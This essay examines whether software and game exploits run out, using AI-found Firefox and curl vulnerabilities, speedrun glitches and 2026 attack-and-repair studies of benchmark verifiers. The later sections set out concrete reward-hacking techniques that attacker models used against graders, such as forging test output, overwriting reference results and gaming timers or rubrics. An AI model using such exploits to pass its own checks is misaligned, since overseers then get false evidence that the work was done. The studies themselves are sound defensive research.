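In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded from the 271 bugs that "the defects are finite" and that finding every one of them is becoming possible. ("Zero-days" are flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about.) It argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert labor finding it, while defenders don't have enough expert labor to search everywhere with the same care. If machines can find every flaw that human experts can,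 defenders can search everywhere without all that labor, and the advantage disappears. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans could find and Mythos Preview could not, and had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects humans to remain capable of finding Firefox's bugs because programmers design the browser in modules so that people can reason about it, which limits how complicated its flaws can be.

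It is easy to accept that any one version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, because it has a limited amount of code. The more important claim, that defenders can find every flaw, has weaker evidence. A model can find examples of every category of flaw and still miss most of the flaws in each category. Experts can understand the bugs a model reports, as expected, because they have to understand a bug to confirm and fix it. An expert who could have found any one of the 271 bugs would still not have found all of them, so the fact that each bug was within human ability is little evidence of how many remain.

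Mozilla was more cautious in its May post, where it wrote that it hadn't yet "bottomed on all the latent bugs" and that scanning still concentrated on particular files and functions. In a footnote to its April post, it also warned that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs could become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve.

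The strongest evidence for Mozilla's optimism is that the models looked for one kind of flaw and didn't find it. Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's *sandbox*, the barrier around the code that displays web pages, by tampering with *prototypes*, shared templates that JavaScript objects inherit from. Instead of fixing each escape separately, Mozilla changed the design so that prototypes in the privileged part of the browser are frozen by default. This closed a whole family of flaws, including ones that nobody had found yet. In 2026, the models tried many times to escape by tampering with prototypes, and the freeze stopped them.

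### Discoveries since May

If Mozilla is right, the number of vulnerabilities found in Firefox should eventually fall even as AI models keep searching as hard as before. So far there is little sign of this. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Firefox 160 followed two weeks later and fixed another 99, according to 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026). Together, the two releases fixed 266, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

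It is harder to say whether the rate has fallen since April. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has released new versions more often since September and has changed how it counts. It used to group the memory bugs it found internally under a single CVE, an identifier in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and one CVE in April covered 154 bugs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so the October and November figures are more comparable to April's count of bugs than to its count of CVEs. Fixes in a release may also have accumulated for longer than two weeks, which makes a monthly rate uncertain.

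About 65% of the new flaws in Firefox 159 were of high severity, compared with 66% of the 271 that Mythos Preview found. If searchers tend to find serious flaws first, that share should fall as flaws run out.

Some of the autumn's discoveries came from GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI released on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and showed that 30 known bugs were worse than Mozilla had thought. Mozilla had already been scanning with AI for months. Some of the 81 may have been in code written since the spring, so the number isn't an exact measure of how many the earlier searches missed.

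The record of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is easier to interpret because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports nearly everything. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposed two tests of depletion. If the tools have found most of the old flaws, newly reported vulnerabilities should mostly be in recent code, so their age should fall toward zero. The number of bug fixes should fall too. In April, neither had begun to fall. The age test uses the same logic as the OpenBSD study, and changes in the overall amount of searching don't affect it much.

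The release notes and Stenberg's weekly emails give the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each release since then.

| curl release in 2026 | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| June 24 | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
| September 2 | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
| October 14 | 42 | 24 | 17.1 |
| December 9 (planned) | 56 | 19 pending | 10.2 |

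The rate of vulnerability fixes in curl has been almost level since June, at roughly nine to ten a month. The low count in September and the high count in October aren't evidence of depletion and then a new surge. The curl team was so overloaded that it refused all vulnerability reports in July, and some of the flaws that people would have reported then probably reached it in August or later. Together, the September and October releases fixed 33 vulnerabilities in 112 days, or 8.8 per 30 days. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026 lists 19 vulnerabilities for the coming release, excluding 25 new low-severity findings from Anthropic's scanning service that the team postponed.

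The supply of vulnerabilities could be shrinking even though the rate of confirmed ones is level, because search effort seems to have increased. In May, the project received a little more than one report a day, according to a post that Willison quotes (2026). During one week in October it received about ten a day. If effort grew and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities didn't, each unit of effort was finding less. But reports are a poor measure of effort, since several people using similar tools may report the same flaw. The maintainers' time could also limit the rate, in which case the table shows how fast they can confirm and fix flaws.

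The standard for counting a vulnerability has also changed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that Anthropic's service reported 45 vulnerabilities in early November. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last report was wrong and suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently stopped treating far-fetched problems as vulnerabilities, so it rejected some that it would have accepted earlier. Without that change, December's figure would probably be higher.

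### When a better searcher arrives

The curl record also shows that one searcher can find little when many vulnerabilities remain. According to AISLE, a security company that works with the project, Stenberg reviewed the results of a Mythos scan of curl's 176,000 lines of C in May and found only one issue that deserved a CVE. The project has since fixed dozens of vulnerabilities. One of them, fixed in October, was only the third high-severity vulnerability since 2021, and Anthropic itself had found it.

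Brady and colleagues' debugging teams showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. They soon found little until a new tester took over. The rate of discovery can fall because one kind of searcher has run out of flaws it can easily find, then jump when a better searcher arrives. The decline in discoveries in OpenBSD's old code is good evidence that the methods of 1998 to 2005 were finding fewer flaws there, but much weaker evidence about what a language model would find in the same code today.

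OpenAI's tests on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, come closer to a controlled comparison because two models used the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built them for 166. These figures measure the ability to exploit flaws rather than find them, but both abilities determine which exploits a policy can reach.

Distinguishing the effect of depletion from the effect of a change in searcher would require running the original model and the newest one on the same old code, each with the original budget. Public vulnerability records rarely allow this comparison because they don't include the effort behind each discovery. Developers of training environments can make it more easily because they can keep old versions of the environments and the attacking models, and can count every attempt.

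## Glitches found over decades in video games that do not change

Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. In the *any%* category they can use *glitches*, faults in the program that let them skip or shorten parts of the game. A useful glitch resembles a reward exploit because it improves the score, here the completion time, without the play that the designers intended. Nintendo could not update its early game cartridges after selling them, so their glitches are permanent, and players have now searched some of these games for more than 20 years.

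The games are closer to a frozen environment than OpenBSD or Firefox, since nobody adds code to a cartridge or fixes its bugs. But search effort is no easier to measure, because speedrunners publish their times but rarely the hours they spent looking for glitches.

### Super Mario Bros.

The fastest known completion of *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) with a standard controller is a *tool-assisted speedrun* from 2019, which takes 4 minutes 54.265 seconds. Players make such runs on an emulator, a program that imitates the console and lets them choose the input for each frame and go back whenever something fails. People playing in real time can now almost match that time.

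| Date | Glitch new to the record run | Record | Seconds above 4:54.265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | None | 5:14 | about 20 |
| April 2007 | Wrong warp and wall jump | 5:00.355 | 6.09 |
| June 2014 | Bullet Bill glitch | 4:57.693 | 3.43 |
| October 2016 | Flagpole glitch | 4:57.194 | 2.93 |
| September 2018 | Pipe clip in World 1-2 | 4:55.913 | 1.65 |
| April 2021 | Flagpole glitch in World 8-1 | 4:54.948 | 0.68 |
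| September 2023 | Faster wrong warp ("Lightning 4-2") | 4:54.631 | 0.37 |
| October 2026 | None | 4:54.299 | 0.03 |

The wrong warp works because the game stores its pipes' destination in a single value and updates it as the player advances. Runners bump into objects to shift Mario's position on the screen, and a pipe then takes him to a shortcut that he would otherwise reach by a slow climb, which saves about five seconds. The flagpole glitch puts Mario inside the block under the flagpole at the end of a level, which skips the animation of him lowering the flag. Each use generally saves 0.35 seconds, because the game moves on to the next level only once every 21 frames. For the same reason, finishing a level three frames sooner usually doesn't shorten the run, except in the last level, where the clock stops immediately.

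The dates in the table show when people could perform a glitch, but some were known long before. Tool-assisted runs already used the flagpole glitch when runners still thought it impossible in real time. In 2016 a glitch hunter wrote a program that searched Mario's possible movements and found a method that people could repeat. Lightning 4-2 was a theoretical possibility in 2018 and first appeared in a record five years later. These glitches existed for decades but became reachable, in the sense used earlier, only when someone found an easier way to do them.

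Since September 2023 runners have set eight more records without a new glitch. These records cut the time by a third of a second in total, all through better play in the last level. Three of them came within 12 weeks of an offer of $5,000 to whoever held the record at the start of 2026, so the pace of records depends on incentives as well as on what is left to find. Runners can also find glitches that don't lead to records. One team discovered how to reprogram one version of the game through the controller, but the trick is too precise for a human to perform and saves no time in any speedrun.

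### Super Mario 64

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) classified 237 glitches from a fan-made encyclopedia. *Super Mario Bros.* had 32 of them and *Super Mario 64* (1996) had 115. The older game has just over 8,000 lines of code, and a reconstruction of the newer one has more than 600,000. That is about four known glitches per thousand lines in the older game and 0.2 in the newer one, though the comparison is rough because the older game is in assembly language and the newer one mostly in C. The lists also contain only glitches that players found and thought worth documenting.

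Half of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* come from mishandled inputs, numbers and memory limits. In *Super Mario 64*, a larger program, 5% come from these faults and 54% come from the order and timing of events. In one of the timing glitches, the game checks that Mario is inside the level while he carries a rabbit called MIPS. When he puts the rabbit down, the game moves him back a few pixels without checking again, so he can end up behind a locked door if his back is to it. A normal player needs 70 stars to reach the final boss. Glitches of this kind reduced the requirement to 16 stars and later to none, and the zero-star record reached 6 minutes 20 seconds in April 2023. Progress on the records has become slow. The 16-star record fell in mid-2026 for the first time in more than three years, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario 64 speedrunning sees its "first 16 star world record"*.

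Another glitch is useless for finishing quickly but valuable under a different scoring rule. The game stores Mario's position as a floating-point number but converts it to a 16-bit integer to check for collisions. Integers of that size wrap around beyond about 32,767, so if Mario moves fast enough he can land far outside the level in a place that the game treats as solid ground. Building up that speed takes 12 hours, but the glitch is an important technique for players who compete to finish levels with as few presses of the jump button as possible.

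Forward and colleagues note that glitch hunters rarely use the automated methods of security researchers, such as fuzzing. Instead, they take the program apart, try to recreate isolated reports, or repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. In another Nintendo game, *The Wind Waker*, players suspected for years that they could skip a barrier before someone did it by accident, and they needed several more years to reproduce it.

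### Ocarina of Time

The speedrun record for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998) shows that a plateau can be misleading. The game takes an ordinary player 20 to 30 hours. Reid (2026), in *Ocarina of Time: Beaten in 4 minutes*, dates the first deliberate use of a glitch in a run to 2005, when the record was 5 hours and 4 minutes. In 2012, a glitch that leads from the first dungeon straight to the last cut the record by almost 12 minutes, to 34:59. According to TheGamer, runners kept more or less the same route for about seven years from 2013. It took them four of those years to get below 17 minutes, and the record was 16:58 at the start of 2020.

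By then someone had found the fault that would end the plateau. According to TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs, a player noticed in October 2019 that an object caught by the hero Link's boomerang turned into a door when Link changed rooms. The cause is what programmers call *use after free*. If the game unloads an object while Link is holding it, the game keeps writing the object's position and angle to the same place in memory. If something else loads there, those numbers overwrite part of it.

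Within two weeks, the same player had used this fault, now called *stale reference manipulation*, to change the contents of treasure chests. Two weeks later, players achieved *arbitrary code execution*, making the game run instructions that the player supplies. They first get part of the game's own code to load where the held object used to be. The object's angle then overwrites an instruction, which sends the processor to data the player controls, such as the direction Link is facing. In the tool-assisted version, the processor eventually runs the button presses on two controllers as code, and six frames of them are enough to start the closing credits.

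The record fell to 12:59 in January 2020, Kotaku reported, and to 9:56 by February, according to Nintendo Life (2020). Soon afterward it was 7:48. A route found in 2021 lets runners reach the credits from the starting area using specially chosen file names, and Digital Trends mentions a former record of 3:55.300. The record had improved by only a minute or two in several years, then fell by more than three quarters in the next few.

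Runners have been poor judges of how much further records could fall. In early 2020 a leading *Ocarina of Time* runner told Kotaku that eight minutes might well be the last whole-minute barrier to fall. In April 2016 the holder of the *Super Mario Bros.* record called his 4:57.260 the limit of his potential. He beat it three times by October 2017, and the record is now almost three seconds lower.

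The program in these runs did not stay entirely the same, either. GamesRadar+'s *Zelda: Ocarina of Time's fastest speedrun just got its first new route* reports that the 2021 route worked only on Nintendo's Wii console, because of a bug in its emulator for the old game. An earlier glitch that had saved about a minute crashed the original console when players first found it. Some of the glitches therefore came from new machines, although code execution itself works on the original console.

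### What started each burst

Players had seen oddities like the boomerang glitch as early as 2007. TASVideos attributes the twelve-year delay to tools, since by 2019 the community could inspect the game's memory closely enough to understand what was happening. This resembles the arrival of better searchers in software security, except that the players and their successors built the tools themselves.

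Reconstructed source code seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The boomerang discovery came two years before volunteers completed a readable version of the *Ocarina of Time* code in late 2021. In October 2026, after almost five years with the complete code, players found a new glitch in which using a bottled item at the moment an attack disappears can change how much damage the attack does. GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda: Ocarina of Time glitch* (2026) reports that this allows a player to beat two bosses without the weapons normally needed.

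A single glitch can also lead to many others. Exploits involving treasure chests, code execution and full control of the game followed the boomerang report within about two months. Both the technique and the bottle glitch carried over to *Majora's Mask*, another Zelda game. Because such discoveries depend on one another, they come in clusters, which violates the assumption in most growth models that discoveries are independent.

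The size of the community presumably matters too. More than 2,000 people have submitted runs of *Super Mario Bros.*, and players share their methods and equipment. But nobody has measured how the number of searchers affects discoveries, so the long plateau in *Ocarina of Time* could reflect fewer people searching as well as a lack of suitable tools.

### The curve of world records

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 records in 25 speedrunning categories. If R(t) is the t-th record in a category, their model is

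log log(R(t)/R(t+1)) = α + β log t + noise.

For small improvements, the inner logarithm nearly equals the fraction by which the record fell. The model therefore makes the typical improvement proportional to t^β. With the average estimates, α = −2.48 and β = −0.93, the first improvement is typically about 8%, the tenth about 1% and the fiftieth about 0.2%.

To test this, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of each later improvement. The average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for always predicting no improvement. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, the advantage nearly disappeared (3.20% against 3.33%), because a few big jumps dominate that measure and no model predicted them. A version that also predicted when records would occur did better at forecasting record times eight weeks ahead (3.17% error against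 3.99%).

The scatter around the curve is wide. About one improvement in 50 should be seven or more times its typical size, and Erdil and Sevilla's observed errors roughly fit that rate. Only a few of the 25 categories made a lasting switch from slow to fast progress, and none clearly did so twice. *On the records* (2017), which compares records across several fields, also finds that progress comes in bursts more in sports and games than in biology and technology.

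Erdil and Sevilla also argue against the idea that each attempt is a random draw from a fixed range of possible times. If it were, beating a record in the best 10% of times would take ten attempts on average, beating one in the best 5% would take 20, and the wait would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. The actual waits are roughly constant or grow slowly. Either the number of attempts rises exponentially or, more plausibly, players learn from earlier runs and build on them.

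The fit cannot determine whether the record times will level off above zero. The predicted times approach a limit above zero if β is below −1, and otherwise they fall toward zero. If two categories had the average α, a record with β = −1.05 would eventually level off at 19% of its first value, while one with β = −0.95 would never level off. After 50 records they would be at about 74% and 70% of the first value, a difference that the scatter could easily hide. Every real game has a shortest possible time, so a curve that falls to zero must eventually stop fitting, but the records so far give little indication of when.

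### A falling payoff and a falling number of glitches

When a record flattens, new discoveries are saving less time, but players may still be making just as many of them. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the known techniques leave two frames to gain. The any% run of *Ocarina of Time* now goes from the starting area to the credits without fighting a boss, so a new way to beat bosses saves no time in it. The bottle glitch may still help in categories that require more of the game, though even there the runner ZFG doesn't expect it to save time automatically.

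Changing the scoring rule can make large improvements possible again, even when the game stays the same. One category of *Super Mario Bros.* speedrun forbids the shortcuts between worlds and makes players complete all 32 levels. Its record fell by more than five seconds in August 2025, the largest improvement in over a decade, while runners in any%, which allows the shortcuts, were competing over hundredths of a second.

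The reward in a training log can level off in the same way, because a policy with one fully reliable exploit gains nothing from a second. But developers can remove the best exploit, which Nintendo could not do with its cartridges. The next one then becomes worth finding, so speedrunning records probably understate how much searching would continue if developers kept removing exploits.

A dispute in early 2020 nearly led to such a repair. Some of the new *Ocarina of Time* runs depended on exact inputs from a second controller, which players held in place with rubber bands. Moderators took those runs off the leaderboard until the community could vote. Before the vote ended, players found a route that needed no second controller and still finished in under eight minutes. The community then allowed the rubber bands anyway.

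Nintendo can update its new games. It released a remake of *Ocarina of Time* on November 5, 2026, and *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* (Kotzer, 2026) reported that players were already breaking it three days later. *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026), from the hobby site Gaming Reinvented, estimates that an update later that month removed about 80% of the tricks runners relied on. A few survived, including a way to escape from a treasure chest game, but the next update, on December 1, removed that one too. A month is too short to learn whether players will find new tricks faster than Nintendo removes them.

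There is also a bias in which games have long records. Erdil and Sevilla took their categories from the 100 most popular games on the main leaderboard site and required at least 50 records in each. A wider sample of 53 categories from the top 1,000 games gave similar results, but it had the same minimum. A game whose useful glitches ran out after ten records would be in neither sample. Famous games also attract far more searchers than an ordinary program does. Forward and colleagues suspect that very few people are still looking for bugs in Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet from the same era as *Super Mario Bros.*

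## What repeated attack and repair does to a fixed environment

Developers can remove a known exploit, which Nintendo could not do with its cartridges, and then search for the next one. Researchers did this in four studies published in 2026. Their experiments measure the supply of exploits more directly than vulnerability records or speedruns can, because the researchers decide who searches and how hard, and in most cases they keep the tasks the same. In some environments, attacks stopped working within a few rounds of repair, while in others a new exploit followed almost every patch.

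### One round after another

Zhong and colleagues use a loop with three language models. An attacker gets the task and tries to pass the verifier without doing the work. It has up to three tries per round, and after the first it also gets a summary of its earlier failures. When a try succeeds, a fixer edits the verifier to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the patch stays and the attacker starts again on the patched verifier. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch and the fixer writes another. The loop ends when all three of the attacker's tries fail or the allotted rounds run out.

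One task from KernelBench shows how this can go. KernelBench asks models to write small programs for a graphics processor (GPU) that compute the same result as a reference program in less time, and it rewards the speedup. Zeng and colleagues ran a later version of the loop on a task that averages the numbers in a large array. The loop found and repaired five exploits:

1. The attacker overwrote the saved reference results with zeros and submitted a program that returned zeros. The fixer stopped every file except the submitted program from reaching the grader.
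2. The submitted program read the saved reference results and returned them as its own. The fixer ran it before those results existed.
3. The program altered the reference program while running. The fixer took away its permission to do so.
4. The program gave correct results while the verifier checked correctness and zeros while it measured speed. The fixer added a check on every timed result.
5. The program computed the answer once and kept returning the stored copy. The fixer supplied new input for every run.

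The attacker then failed three times, and the loop labeled the task robust. But a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found a sixth exploit. The exploit did the calculation on the CPU and gave the GPU only tiny operations. The timer measured only the GPU, so it recorded a large speedup.

Each of these needed its own repair, so the task had at least six mechanisms, although a more thorough first repair might have stopped the first three together. The example also shows two ways to measure the remaining exploits. One is whether the loop's own attacker still finds any, and the other is the *attack success rate* of attackers that took no part in the repairs, which is the share of their deliberate attempts to cheat that earn the reward. Here the loop's attacker had found nothing more, but an outside attacker still could.

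### Ten benchmarks after one patch

BenchJack found the 219 flaws that Wang and colleagues counted. The tool has a coding agent read a benchmark's source code, list its flaws and build an exploit that passes as many tasks as possible without solving any. A second agent then patched each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, so BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch.

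| Benchmark | Tasks hackable at first | Tasks hackable after one patch and a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld (desktop computing) | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena (network management) | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 90% | 90% |
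| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE (long software projects) | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four lost more than half of their hackable share. In most of the others, the new exploit easily got around the patch. The SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the attacker padded its files with comments until they exceeded that size. On Terminal-Bench, the patch put secret random markers around the genuine test output. The attacker replaced the shell program that ran the tests, so fake results appeared between the markers. The FrontierSWE patch searched for a trustworthy copy of the Python interpreter but could accept one that the agent had tampered with.

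These three benchmarks run the agent and the grader in the same container, where the agent has administrator rights. The agent can therefore replace anything the grader relies on, including the programs a patch uses to protect the grader. Wang and colleagues conclude that such flaws require a redesign, because a code change cannot supply the missing boundary between agent and grader.

Padded files, a fake shell and a doctored interpreter are one mechanism, because all three depend on the agent's control over the place where grading happens. Grading in a separate container would stop them together, whereas patching each one separately makes them look like three mechanisms. The supply of exploits on these benchmarks seems endless largely because each patch blocks only part of one mechanism.

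The two software repair benchmarks support this explanation. The patched SWE-bench Pro gave the agent's code a read-only workspace, cut off the network and interpreted the test output outside the container. BenchJack could still cheat on tasks from three Python projects. In two, it used an automatically loaded file in a subfolder, which worked because the patch removed such files only from the top folder. In the third, it supplied a fake Python interpreter. Its exploits did not work on the 465 tasks in other languages. The patched SWE-bench Verified still interpreted output that the agent's code could forge, and 80% of its tasks remained hackable.

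Separating the answers from the agent does not always keep the agent from finding them. The MLE-bench patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the test data still included row identifiers from public datasets, so an agent with network access could look up the answers.

Wang and colleagues continued the loop on the four benchmarks that had improved most. After three rounds, all four were below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld had reached zero. The flaws left after the first round had been fairly simple. OSWorld includes impossible tasks on which the right response is to give up. The first patch required at least three actions before giving up, so the attacker waited three times first. On WebArena, a single answer listing every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no", matched many of the short reference answers.

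These results are weak evidence about the other six benchmarks, since the researchers chose these four because they had responded well to the first patch. The hackable share also measures how many tasks one exploit reaches, not how many mechanisms exist. BenchJack's instructions were to keep the exploit simple, and its second attacks on WebArena and OSWorld each used just one trick. A result of zero means that one agent found no working exploit in one more audit.

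### KernelBench: old attacks fail while new ones appear

Zhong and colleagues ran their loop on KernelBench's 100 basic tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as attacker and fixer. The tasks share one verifier, so the fixers could exchange patches through a common store. The attacker could read the verifier's source code for most of the run.

The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired verifier for one task, matrix multiplication. The model could not see the verifier's source code. It had instructions for one of 15 published cheating strategies in 133 attempts and no hints in 49. An attack counted as successful if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12 times.

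| Round | Attacks with hints that succeeded | Attacks without hints that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The rebound in round 5 comes from a correction that the researchers made after the loop had finished. To save time, they had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the fixer got no warning when its patches blocked the function. Before the correction, the round 5 verifier stopped all attacks without hints and all but 5% of those with hints, but it also rejected every honest solution. The researchers later had the fixer relax two over-strict defenses in the final verifier and applied the same change to the earlier versions.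 The round 5 verifier then accepted the honest solutions, but it also accepted most of the attacks. From round 8 onward, the attack success rate stayed at zero after the change, so other defenses must have been stopping the attacks by then.

The zeros also apply more narrowly than the table suggests, because the researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because an attacker that sees neither the verifier nor its verdicts would submit the same programs anyway. That is right for such an attacker, but a policy in training receives verdicts as rewards and can adapt to a patch.

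The loop's own attacker did adapt, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. One exploit from the run relied on speedup being calculated as the reference program's time divided by the submission's time. The attacker found the reference program in memory and gave it extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers in the loop succeeded with this idea twice, while none of the 49 attacks without hints did. The verifier could still be exploited, but apparently no longer in ways that an attacker was likely to find without seeing the source.

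A loop can also stop much too early. In another version, the attacker could not read the source and the fixers did not share patches. That loop stopped after two rounds and marked the task as robust, although 52% of the attacks with hints still worked. Claude Opus 4.7, attacking without hints, succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before the repairs.

### Terminal Bench: a smaller improvement

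The same method achieved less on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks that mostly have their own tests. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%. With instructions for eight tricks that people had devised, it fell only from 50% to 39%. The most effective trick leaves a program running in the background that replaces the test script when it arrives. It worked 87% of the time before the repairs and 73% afterward.

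Repair sometimes made matters worse. In a version where the attacker could not read the source but the fixers shared patches, the rate of successful attacks with hints rose from 43% to 51%, excluding honest solutions. The researchers suggest that the loop's attacker never tried tricks of this kind, so the fixer left them open, and that the fixer's patches added scripts that the tricks could take over. If so, the patches introduced new openings, as in the earlier models of imperfect repair.

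Patching the verifier cannot fix some tasks, such as the one described earlier that requires the agent to overwrite a file before deleting it.

### Fifteen rounds against Opus 5

Zeng and colleagues changed the loop in several ways. Before any attack, they moved each verifier into a fresh container and copied over only the listed files that the agent was supposed to produce. The attacker could read the source in every round. A patch had to pass a review, accept every honest solution on record, and let a new solver succeed without help. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak OpenAI model, did both the attacking and the fixing.

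They tested the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. At each checkpoint, Opus 5 made three new attempts per task, so the figures measure how well a fresh attacker did against that version. It could see the verifier in one set of attempts but not in another.

| Round | Attack success without sight of the verifier | Attack success with sight of the verifier | Honest attempts accepted |
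|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after separation) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

When attackers could not see the verifier, their success rate barely changed after round 5. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 306 over the next ten rounds, and chance alone would typically move such a count by about six. The data therefore fit a plateau near 12% about as well as they fit a very slow decline.

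When attackers could see the verifier, their success rate was still falling by about one percentage point per round at the end. If each further round cut the rate by the same fraction as rounds 5 to 15 did, it would halve about every 48 rounds and reach 5% after about 175 more. That might be affordable, since the original run cost about $1.45 per task in model fees. But we can't be sure from the data that the decline would continue for that long.

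The plateau probably reflects Luna's limits more than a shortage of flaws. The loop stops working on a task once Luna has failed three times against a repaired version, even if Opus 5 could still break it. In a comparison run on the same tasks, Luna could not read the source, and Opus 5's success rate without seeing the verifier leveled off at about 25%, twice as high as when Luna could read it. If the rate had leveled off because exploits were running out, the level would not depend on what Luna could see. A developer could test this by restarting the loop at round 15 with a stronger attacker and seeing whether the rate began to fall again.

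Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 53 KernelBench tasks and found an even larger gap between the two kinds of attack. After the repairs, Opus 5 never succeeded when it could not see the verifier, but it succeeded in 81% of attempts when it could. A verifier can therefore look completely secure if it is tested only against attackers that cannot see it. On 155 SETA tasks, the final success rates were 35% when the verifier was hidden and 74% when it was visible.

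### Exploits that target the patches

Some of the exploits found in later rounds did not exist when the loop began. One Terminal Bench task asks for a bug fix in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The first exploit replaced the tests with fake ones, so the fixer added tests that the agent could not edit. Those tests relied on a comparison function from another library, and the attacker made that function accept everything. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it while the tests were running. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and the fixer blocked each of these. Opus 5 then tried three times to exploit the task and failed each time, even though it could see the verifier.

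The patches in this case created new flaws, but later rounds of repair fixed them. A one-time repair can leave such flaws in place. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task against the unpatched version, then repaired it against all of them at once. On the Astropy task, this repair also relied on the library's comparison function, and Opus 5 broke it in all three attempts.

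When Opus 5 could see the verifier, its success rate across all 102 tasks was 83.3% after the one-time repair and 63.1% after the loop. Both methods used the same checks on honest work, but the loop used much more compute, so attacking again after each patch does not account for all of the difference.

### Patches that reject honest work

A fixer can always reduce cheating by making a task harder to pass, even honestly, so a lower attack success rate is progress only if honest solutions still pass. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal Bench run, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, even though a solver had approved every patch. One task was to repair a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference, which stopped agents from passing by merely claiming that the program worked. The test also rejected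 honest solutions that had changed the formula in a reasonable way.

Zeng and colleagues removed all of their checks to measure what the checks contributed. Without them, the verifier accepted 71% of honest work at round 15, compared with 91% in the full loop, and most of the decline occurred in the first two rounds. Opus 5's attacks also succeeded less often when it could see the verifier, at 57.5% instead of 63.1%, so a comparison based only on attacks would have favored the version that rejected far more honest work.

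Replaying old solutions does not catch every mistake in a patch. On a task that asks for a command-line image classifier, one patched verifier accepted all 11 recorded solutions but failed a new one because it needed a file that the verifier no longer copied. The fixer added that file to the list of files to copy and kept the defense.

In training, an over-strict patch can also help the remaining exploits spread, because it leaves fewer honest successes to compete with them.

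### Rubrics and the next mistake

Many tasks have no tests to run. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as answering clinical questions, where a grading model scores each answer against a *rubric*, a weighted list of things the answer should include or avoid. A language model wrote both the tasks and the rubrics.

Before a task enters training, an attacker model sees its rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The attacker's lead is its score minus the honest answer's score. A repair step then adds criteria that favor the honest answer, and it may also rewrite the task, so this environment is less fixed than the others. After each repair, the attacker tries again.

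After at most two such rounds, the attacker's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01. But when Dai and colleagues patched rubrics during training, the attacker found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases (84%).

The two results come from different stages, and the first measures how much an exploit gains, while the second shows whether another one exists. An attacker can keep finding exploits that gain less and less. The average lead also falls partly because of selection, since the procedure adopts a rewrite only if the new attack has a smaller lead than the old one. Before training, the attacker counts as winning unless the honest answer is ahead by at least 0.20, so an "exploit" by that standard may earn no more than honest work.

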